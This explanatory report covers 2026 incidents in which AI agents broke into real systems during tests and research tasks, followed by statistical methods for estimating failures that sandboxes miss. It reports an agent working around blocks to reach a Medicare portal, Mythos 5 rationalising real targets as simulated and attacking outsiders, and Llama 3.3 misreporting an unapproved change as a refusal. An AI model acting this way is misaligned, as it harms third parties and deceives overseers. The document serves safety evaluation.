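| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of old runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
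| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, where it sat for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. The government announced the breach on September 24, 97 days after it happened.

Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, so about 12 to 16 weeks passed before the review began on July 23. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests that day, identified all three incidents by the next, and notified the organizations on July 27. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

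AISI was much faster. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had an even better view of the attack, but presumably saw a suspicious contribution and could not have known that a government test was behind it.

All of these cases came to light because a developer searched its own records. Testers relying on outside complaints would have learned nothing from the two organizations in Anthropic's review or from Medicare. Developers who haven't searched as hard may well have other cases in their records, including some that the victims can't report because they never found out.

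Delay also changes the effects. Stolen credentials are useful until someone replaces them, and the weakness in the Medicare portal was presumably open to other intruders all summer. A tester who monitored the portal for 30 days after the breach would have found only some copied files and a small test file on the server. Four months later, the effects would include a government task force, a rapid review by several agencies, a complaint from the prime minister to OpenAI's chief executive, and more support for a law on AI safety.

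Some of those later effects came from OpenAI's slow response rather than the agent's actions. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, objected to both the breach and the delay before any notification. If OpenAI had emailed in June, there would probably still have been an investigation, but perhaps with less anger.

### A failure of the model or of the test

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. It argues mainly that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. It was therefore arguably reasonable for Claude to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so realistic details are little evidence that a target is real.

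Irregular ran similar exercises on OpenAI's models, also with an internet connection that shouldn't have been there. One of those models, like Anthropic's Opus 4.7, broke into a real website because the made-up target had the same name. Since models from two companies made the same mistake in the same test environment, the environment is a likely cause.

The argument works less well for AISI's test, where the agents had internet access by design. Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". AISI accepts part of the blame, because it hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet and some tasks appeared unsolvable. But it also found that agents sometimes behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs.

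Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated is also suspicious. In the PyPI case, it first reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was fake, because it didn't recognize the organizations, all genuine, that vouched for the security of its connections, and because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

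Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied the attack on the open-source project. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers have such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All 15 supported the idea of a simulation, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

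The researchers take this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it continue. If these were honest mistakes, one might expect a few in the other direction. This isn't conclusive, because a model that has mostly encountered simulated people in tests could lean towards concluding that someone is simulated without any motive. But the researchers also found that Mythos 5 continued to attack in situations where it said, when asked, that the maintainer was real, which suggests that its view of the maintainer didn't determine whether it attacked.

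When models attacked in these experiments, they often did so without any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. A false belief about the target can't excuse an attack if the model never considered whether anyone could get hurt.

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new models. That explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's case, where a government body caught the activity through its own monitoring and then published a list of its own mistakes.

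Both sides of the dispute are partly right. If the connection had been closed, none of these outsiders would have been affected. If AISI had tested only the five other models, the outsiders in its case would probably have been left alone too. The set-up and the model were both necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which one was to blame.

The question matters more for predicting what agents will do in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to hack anything. The Medicare case is the best evidence that the fault isn't only in the tests and that fixing them wouldn't be enough. The agent had an ordinary research task, and according to Albanese it met several blocks and found a way around them. It lacked the safeguards of a public model, so the case doesn't prove that a commercial product would have done the same.

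AISI has since become more careful about connections. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI researchers as saying that they ran their latest network test entirely "with the internet off". A configuration error still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended, but this time they couldn't reach anyone outside it. If other testers do the same, fewer outsiders will be harmed, but researchers will also have fewer accidents from which to learn what happens after an upload.

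## Estimating the size of the undercount

Accidents like these can prove that an effect is possible, but a tester can't use them to estimate how often it will happen. To estimate how much a sandbox misses, the tester needs a planned sample of real re-executions.

Suppose the invented shop gives its agent 100 tasks in a sandbox, each concerning one customer's order. A failure means that the agent wrongly cancels the order. The sandbox flags 20 of the runs as failures. The shop repeats all 20 for real, with customers who have agreed to take part, and the agent fails again in 15. The shop also repeats a random 20 of the 80 unflagged runs in the same way, and the agent fails in 2.

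| Sandbox result | Runs | Repeated for real | Real failures seen | Real failures estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 17 | 23 |

The sandbox reported 20 failures and the estimated true number is 23, so U, the ratio of estimated to reported failures, is 1.15. Of the 20 reported failures, 15 were real, which gives a precision of 75% (15/20) and a recall of about 65% (15/23).

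The weak point is the 8, which rests on two observed failures. An exact 95% interval contains every true rate that could produce the observed count without a coincidence of less than 2.5% in either direction. For 2 failures in 20 runs, it goes from about 1% to 32%. Applied to 80 runs, that is between 1 and 25 missed failures, so U could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2. (The shop has already seen two missed failures, so 1 is too low. A calculation that treats the 80 runs as a fixed pool gives 2 to 23.)

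After 40 real re-executions, the shop still doesn't know whether its sandbox undercounts or overcounts. A study ten times as large with the same proportions would put U between 1.0 and 1.35.

### Why the unflagged runs matter

Repeating only the flagged runs cannot give a U above 1, because each repeat can only confirm a failure or remove it from the count. In this study, the shop would have confirmed 15 of 20 flagged runs and put U at 0.75.

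The same 15 confirmations are compatible with no missed failures, in which case U would be 0.75, and with 80 missed failures, in which case U would be 4.75.

A purely random sample has the opposite drawback, because it finds few misses when misses are rare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI-assigned labels, gives an example in which 13% of postings belong to the group of interest and the AI misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, spread over ten subgroups. The paper's remedy, like the replay study's, is to sample unflagged cases more heavily where misses are likely.

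Re-executing a case once is also a noisy test of it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 tasks in a simulated company's database. No model caused damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task in the main pool that caused damage at least once, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. The average in a second pool was 57.5%, but it covered only five combinations. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so these figures probably don't describe ordinary work.

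This randomness affects precision and recall much more than it affects the total. For example, a perfect sandbox might test an agent that has a 20% chance of failing each task. The sandbox flags 20 of 100 runs. When the shop repeats all 100 for real, 4 of the flagged runs and 16 of the others fail. The total is 20 both times, so U is correctly 1, but precision and recall are both only 20% even though the sandbox is perfect.

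So the five unconfirmed flags in the shop's study may not all be false alarms. To find out, the shop would have to repeat the same tasks many times. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, the chance of seeing no damage drops below 5% only after 18 runs.

### Two-phase sampling

The calculation behind the 23 uses two-phase sampling, in which the tester applies a cheap but fallible measure to every case, then an expensive and accurate one to a sample. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits an early version to Tenenbein, who in 1970 also worked out how to divide a budget between the two measures.

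Each real failure counts for as many runs as it represents:

F = Σ (N/n) · x

F is the estimated number of real failures. For each group, N is the number of runs, n is the number that the tester repeated, and x is the number that failed for real. In the shop's study,

F = (20/20) · 15 + (80/20) · 2 = 23

Each failure among the unflagged runs has a weight of 4, so one more or one fewer failure would have changed the estimate by 4 and U by 0.2.

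The method works even if the sandbox is inaccurate, as long as the tester chooses the runs at random within each group and knows the chance of choosing each one. It also treats the real result as the truth, which requires a careful check of what happened. In 12 of 16 runs of one of Khurdi's tasks, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that needed a board's approval but declared that it had refused. Someone who read only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe refusals.

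The shop could have divided its 40 repeats more efficiently. In the most efficient split, each group's share is proportional to N·√(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's real failure rate. With rates of 75% and 10%, that means about 11 flagged runs and 29 unflagged ones. The standard error of F would fall modestly, from about 4.6 failures to about 4.0, but the shop would need a pilot study to estimate the rates in advance.

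In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on a real benchmark of 508 questions that a model must turn into database queries. (This is a different Liu team from the one that wrote about the sim-to-real gap.) An AI review flagged 73 questions whose official answers looked wrong. Two experts checked all 73 and a sample of the rest, and judged 54.8% of the flagged questions defective.

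If the researchers had stopped there, they would have reported 40 defective questions. The weighted estimate for the whole benchmark is 17.5%, or about 89 defective questions, which gives a U of about 1.2 and a recall of about 45%. The 95% interval for the defect rate runs from 12.2% to 22.8%, so U could be between about 0.85 and 1.6. About three-quarters of the variance came from questions that the AI review had not examined.

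Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, applied the method to agent transcripts. They built AI scanners that look for flaws such as leaked answers or broken tools. For each benchmark, people checked up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, and the researchers weighted the results. Individual scanners caught 17% to 93% of the flaws that people confirmed, depending on the model and the type of flaw. These rates may be somewhat too high because the people checking could see what the scanners had flagged.

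The rates are also uncertain, because a good estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, finding that many requires reading about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. Even with the targeted design, Mohl and colleagues struggled to reach 100.

### Correcting for known error rates

Repeating runs for every new test is expensive. If the shop already knows how often its sandbox misses failures and raises false alarms, it can correct a new count with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

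*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let θ be the share of runs with a real failure. The sandbox flags some of these and some harmless runs too, so the share it flags is

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Here s is the sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and c is the specificity, the share of harmless runs that the sandbox leaves unflagged. Solving for θ gives

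θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

In the shop's study, s is 15/23 and c is 72/77, or about 94%. With 20% of runs flagged, the formula returns 23%. That is no surprise, since both error rates come from the same study. The formula becomes useful when the shop tests the agent on new tasks and doesn't repeat any of them:

| Share of new runs flagged | Estimated share with real failures | U |
|---|---|---|
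| 10% | 6.0% | 0.60 |
| 15% | 14.5% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 23.0% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 1.43 |

U more than doubles across the rows, even though the sandbox and its error rates stay the same. When real failures are rare, most flags are false alarms and the sandbox overcounts, but as failures become common, misses outnumber false alarms and it undercounts. Multiplying every new count by 1.15 would therefore be correct in only one row.

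If the sandbox flags fewer than 6.5% of the runs, the estimate falls below zero. A true rate can't be negative, so the cause must be either chance or a wrong error rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem with an AI judge that checked film recommendations. The judge's specificity for the film catalogue was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

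The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

In the worst case, the test flags nothing, so p is zero and the formula can't give a positive estimate, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

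The language model that judged the conversations flagged more possible problems than this suggests. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the notes didn't affect the pass-or-fail check, which responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. For this shop, reading the notes would have helped more than any statistical correction.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate what the formula would imply for a check that flags 10% of conversations. With a recall of around 20%, the true share would be three to six times as high. They call this factor only directional, since they did not measure specificity, their recall counts recurring types of defect instead of individual defects, and their test conversations included extra examples of the kinds the check handles worst.

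A corrected number needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the error rates and the new count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which estimates how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, computes such an interval by simulation. It redraws the papers and the error rates 10,000 times, applies the correction formula each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The shop could do the same with its runs in place of the papers.

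In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction shrank a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The interval around the corrected figure included zero, so the results no longer clearly showed a difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to narrow the interval by choosing which cases people should label.

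### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the two kinds of run for different jobs. Many simulated runs give a precise but possibly biased average, and a small set of tasks that the tester runs both ways measures the bias:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first sum is over N simulated tasks, and the second is over n tasks that have both a sandbox result and a real one. For each task, f is the sandbox result and Y is the real result, each coded as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

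Suppose the shop runs 2,000 more tasks of the same kind in the sandbox, which flags 18% of them. The original study estimated 8 misses and 5 false alarms per 100 runs, so the real rate was 3 points above the simulated one. Adding those 3 points to 18% gives a new estimate of 21%. The shop has to use the weighted figures because it deliberately repeated a larger share of the flagged runs than of the unflagged ones. A plain average would have been enough if it had chosen all its repeats at random.

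The Rogan-Gladen formula would give 19.6% for the same 2,000 runs. The answers differ because prediction-powered inference assumes that the old and new tasks come from the same mix, so that the fall in flagged runs from 20% to 18% is due to chance. Rogan-Gladen allows for real failures having become rarer, but assumes that the sandbox's error rates haven't changed. If the shop has switched to easier tasks, Rogan-Gladen is the better choice.

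A refinement called PPI++ gives the simulation less weight when it is a poor guide:

estimate = real rate in the study + λ · (flagged share in the new runs − flagged share in the study)

Setting λ to 1 gives the same estimate as before, and setting it to 0 leaves out the simulation. The best value for the shop is about 0.65, which gives 23% + 0.65 · (18% − 20%) = 21.7%.

Roboticists already use this method because real robot trials take longer than simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They tested it on 60 objects both in reality and in simulation, then on as many as 700 more in simulation only. The extra simulations reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have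 taken to reach the same width with real trials alone. For a second robot controller, the reduction was just over 20%.

The saving depends on how closely the two results correlate across tasks. The correlation was 0.72 for the first controller and 0.59 for the second. When Badithela and colleagues dropped a difficult starting position from the second test, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. Adding more simulated trials, up to 50,000, didn't solve this, because the interval stopped shrinking once uncertainty about the bias dominated. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to fine-grained robot tasks.

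At the disagreement rate in the shop's study, unlimited sandbox runs would reduce the number of real runs needed by at most about 27% with λ at 1, or about 38% with the best λ. That helps with counting wrong cancellations but not lost sales. The sandbox records zero lost sales for every task, so f is always 0 and the estimate is the average of the real results. For anything the sandbox doesn't simulate, the tester has to rely on real observations.

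### From failures to effects

To estimate damage, the tester multiplies the corrected number of failures by the average effect of each. In the invented shop, a wrong cancellation leads to five events, including the cancellation itself, so 23 failures lead to 115 events. The sandbox logged one event for each of its 20 flags. U measured in events is therefore 115/20, or 5.75, with a range of 4 to 10 based on the interval for missed failures.

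For lost sales, both numbers are uncertain. The hypothetical test with 200 customers found 9 lost sales per 100 cancellations, with a plausible range of 2 to 16. The estimate for 100 tasks is

23 × 0.09 ≈ 2.1 lost sales

A standard approximation gives a final range of about 0.4 to 4.6 lost sales. It uses the ratio of each end of a range to its estimate. The upper ends are 1.74 and 1.78 times their estimates. The tester takes the logarithms of these ratios, squares them, adds them, takes the square root, and converts the result back from a logarithm, which gives a combined ratio of about 2.2. The lower ends are combined the same way. Multiplying the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together would give 0.3 to 6.4, which is too wide because both estimates are unlikely to be off by that much in the same direction at once.

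The multiplication assumes that the failures the sandbox missed do as much damage, on average, as those it caught, but they may do more. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 customer cases that it should have left alone. The run was still rated low on Khurdi's severity scale, which is based on the type of action and not on how often the agent repeats it. If one of the shop's two missed failures had cancelled 189 orders, its weight of four would have added 756 cancellations to the estimate. The tester should therefore measure effects separately for flagged and unflagged failures, and repeat as many of the runs that could have done large damage as possible.

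Some links in the chain will have no measurement. The participants in the replay study agreed to keep the matter private, so nobody knows how many ordinary customers would have posted about a wrong cancellation. Without further assumptions, the number for 23 failures could be anywhere from 0 to 23, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

A mild assumption can narrow the range. Suppose 10% of the participants complained to the shop, and it seems safe to assume that ordinary customers complain at least as often. The tester can then report at least two and at most 23 complaints per 100 tasks.

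For a very rare and costly effect, it can be more helpful to ask how common it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that per 100 tasks, the agent saves the shop 500 euros but makes 23 wrong cancellations that cost 10 euros each, leaving a net saving of 270 euros. If one wrong cancellation in about 170,000 leads to a scandal that costs 2 million euros, the expected cost of scandals equals that saving. No replay study could rule out a rate that low, so the shop would do better to limit what the agent can cancel than to pay for a larger study.

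### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The same interval calculation applies to the counts from the 2026 incidents:

| Count | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents in 141,006 Anthropic runs | 0.002% | 0.0004% to 0.006% |
| 10 runs with unsanctioned actions out of 122 at the UK's AI Security Institute | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| Mythos 5 only, 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| Five models with no such actions, 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

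The first rate is about one in 47,000, with an interval from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. Using it as the rate at which a deployed agent attacks outsiders would be a serious mistake.

To estimate that risk, the tester should divide the number of incidents by the number of runs with a live connection, because the other runs couldn't have reached an outsider. Live runs were probably a minority of those Anthropic reviewed. Three incidents would be a rate of 0.3% if only 1,000 runs had been live, and 3% if only 100 had been.

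The count of three incidents was also too low. The original review relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and Anthropic later learned that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Randomly sampling the 141,006 runs could not have revealed this incident, because they didn't include it. Two-phase sampling corrects for failures that a reviewer overlooks in the listed runs, but not for runs missing from the list.

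The total also changed, to roughly 481 million transcripts in the later search, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, which makes Claude look about 2,500 times safer than the first calculation did, even though the later search found one more incident.

The UK AI Security Institute's test has a better denominator because every agent was deliberately given a live connection. But the 8.2% combines results from seven models, and an individual model's results are more relevant to an operator who uses only that model. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of 8%.

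All of these intervals assume independent runs. The institute's runs were not independent, so the true uncertainty in its results is larger. None of the four figures is a deployment rate, because the tasks involved hacking and the models ran without their usual safeguards.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test with no failures still gives an upper limit. If the true failure rate is r and the judge catches a share s of failures, the chance that n runs show none is

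(1 − rs)ⁿ

If a judge that catches every failure finds none in 100 test runs, the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 3%. A shop that handles a million orders could therefore have as many as 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

The limit is weaker when the judge misses some flaws. Using this reasoning, Mohl and colleagues calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts with human reviewers who catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 with scanners that catch half.

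*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from a small test by estimating how close each request came to causing a failure. A request that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries will probably look safe in a normal test. If the tester can estimate that probability for every request, they can use the highest estimates to forecast how the risk grows as the number of requests increases.

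Let p be the probability that a request causes the failure. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and draw on a result from the statistics of extremes. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a high score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the much larger number of requests expected in use.

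For example, suppose the worst request in 100 makes the shop's agent fail 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 makes it fail 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again:

| Number of requests | −ln p of the worst one | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
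| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

The last two rows are forecasts. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 requests could predict that 100,000 requests would include at least one that is quite likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In one set of tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is an improvement because underestimates give false reassurance, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for anyone budgeting for the damage.

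The researchers extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would take six. They also assume that requests in actual use resemble those in the test, but a determined attacker will adapt.

Jones and colleagues mostly studied single answers, whose probability a tester can compute directly from the model. But an agent's wrong cancellation may follow 30 tool calls, so the tester would have to run each task hundreds of times to estimate how likely that mistake is. The result would be a forecast of what happens in the sandbox at a larger scale, so the tester would still have to correct it for the sandbox's errors and then multiply it by the downstream effects.

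### Whether a factor can transfer

Even a company that can't afford its own study has good reasons not to borrow a factor from someone else's. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the same judge's error rate was 2.3% on a catalogue of films, 7.5% on one from Yelp and 21.8% on one from Amazon. OpenAI's predictions of how often ChatGPT would misbehave were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, but by about 21 in one case. U also changes with the failure rate even when the sandbox stays the same, so a new agent that makes fewer mistakes needs a new factor.

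The formulas have this problem too, because reusing a judge's error rates for a different model requires assuming that the judge treats both models alike. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this assumption judge invariance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* makes a similar assumption for comparisons between human reviewers and describes it as plausible but untested.

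Suppose five shops have each measured U very accurately, and got 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.9 and 3.0. The typical value is about 1.4, but the results vary so much that a sixth shop should expect a U between 0.3 and 7 (a 95% prediction interval on a logarithmic scale). The sixth shop would learn from these studies that its sandbox count could be off by more than a factor of two, but not whether to correct the count up or down.

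The objection is therefore right about a single multiplier, but it is a poor reason to use the raw sandbox count instead. Using the raw count assumes a multiplier of exactly 1, usually without evidence.

Keeping the parts of the estimate separate also helps, because they change for different reasons. The number of webhooks that a cancellation triggers depends on the shop's software, so it stays the same when the shop switches to a new model. How often customers buy elsewhere depends on the customers and the competition. The sandbox's recall depends on the emulator and the agent, so it could change with every new model.

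A shop that replaces its agent could keep the first two figures and repeat only the 40 real runs. If it moves to another order system, it has to trace the webhooks again. After a year, it should probably recheck everything, starting with a new random sample of the runs its sandbox classified as safe.
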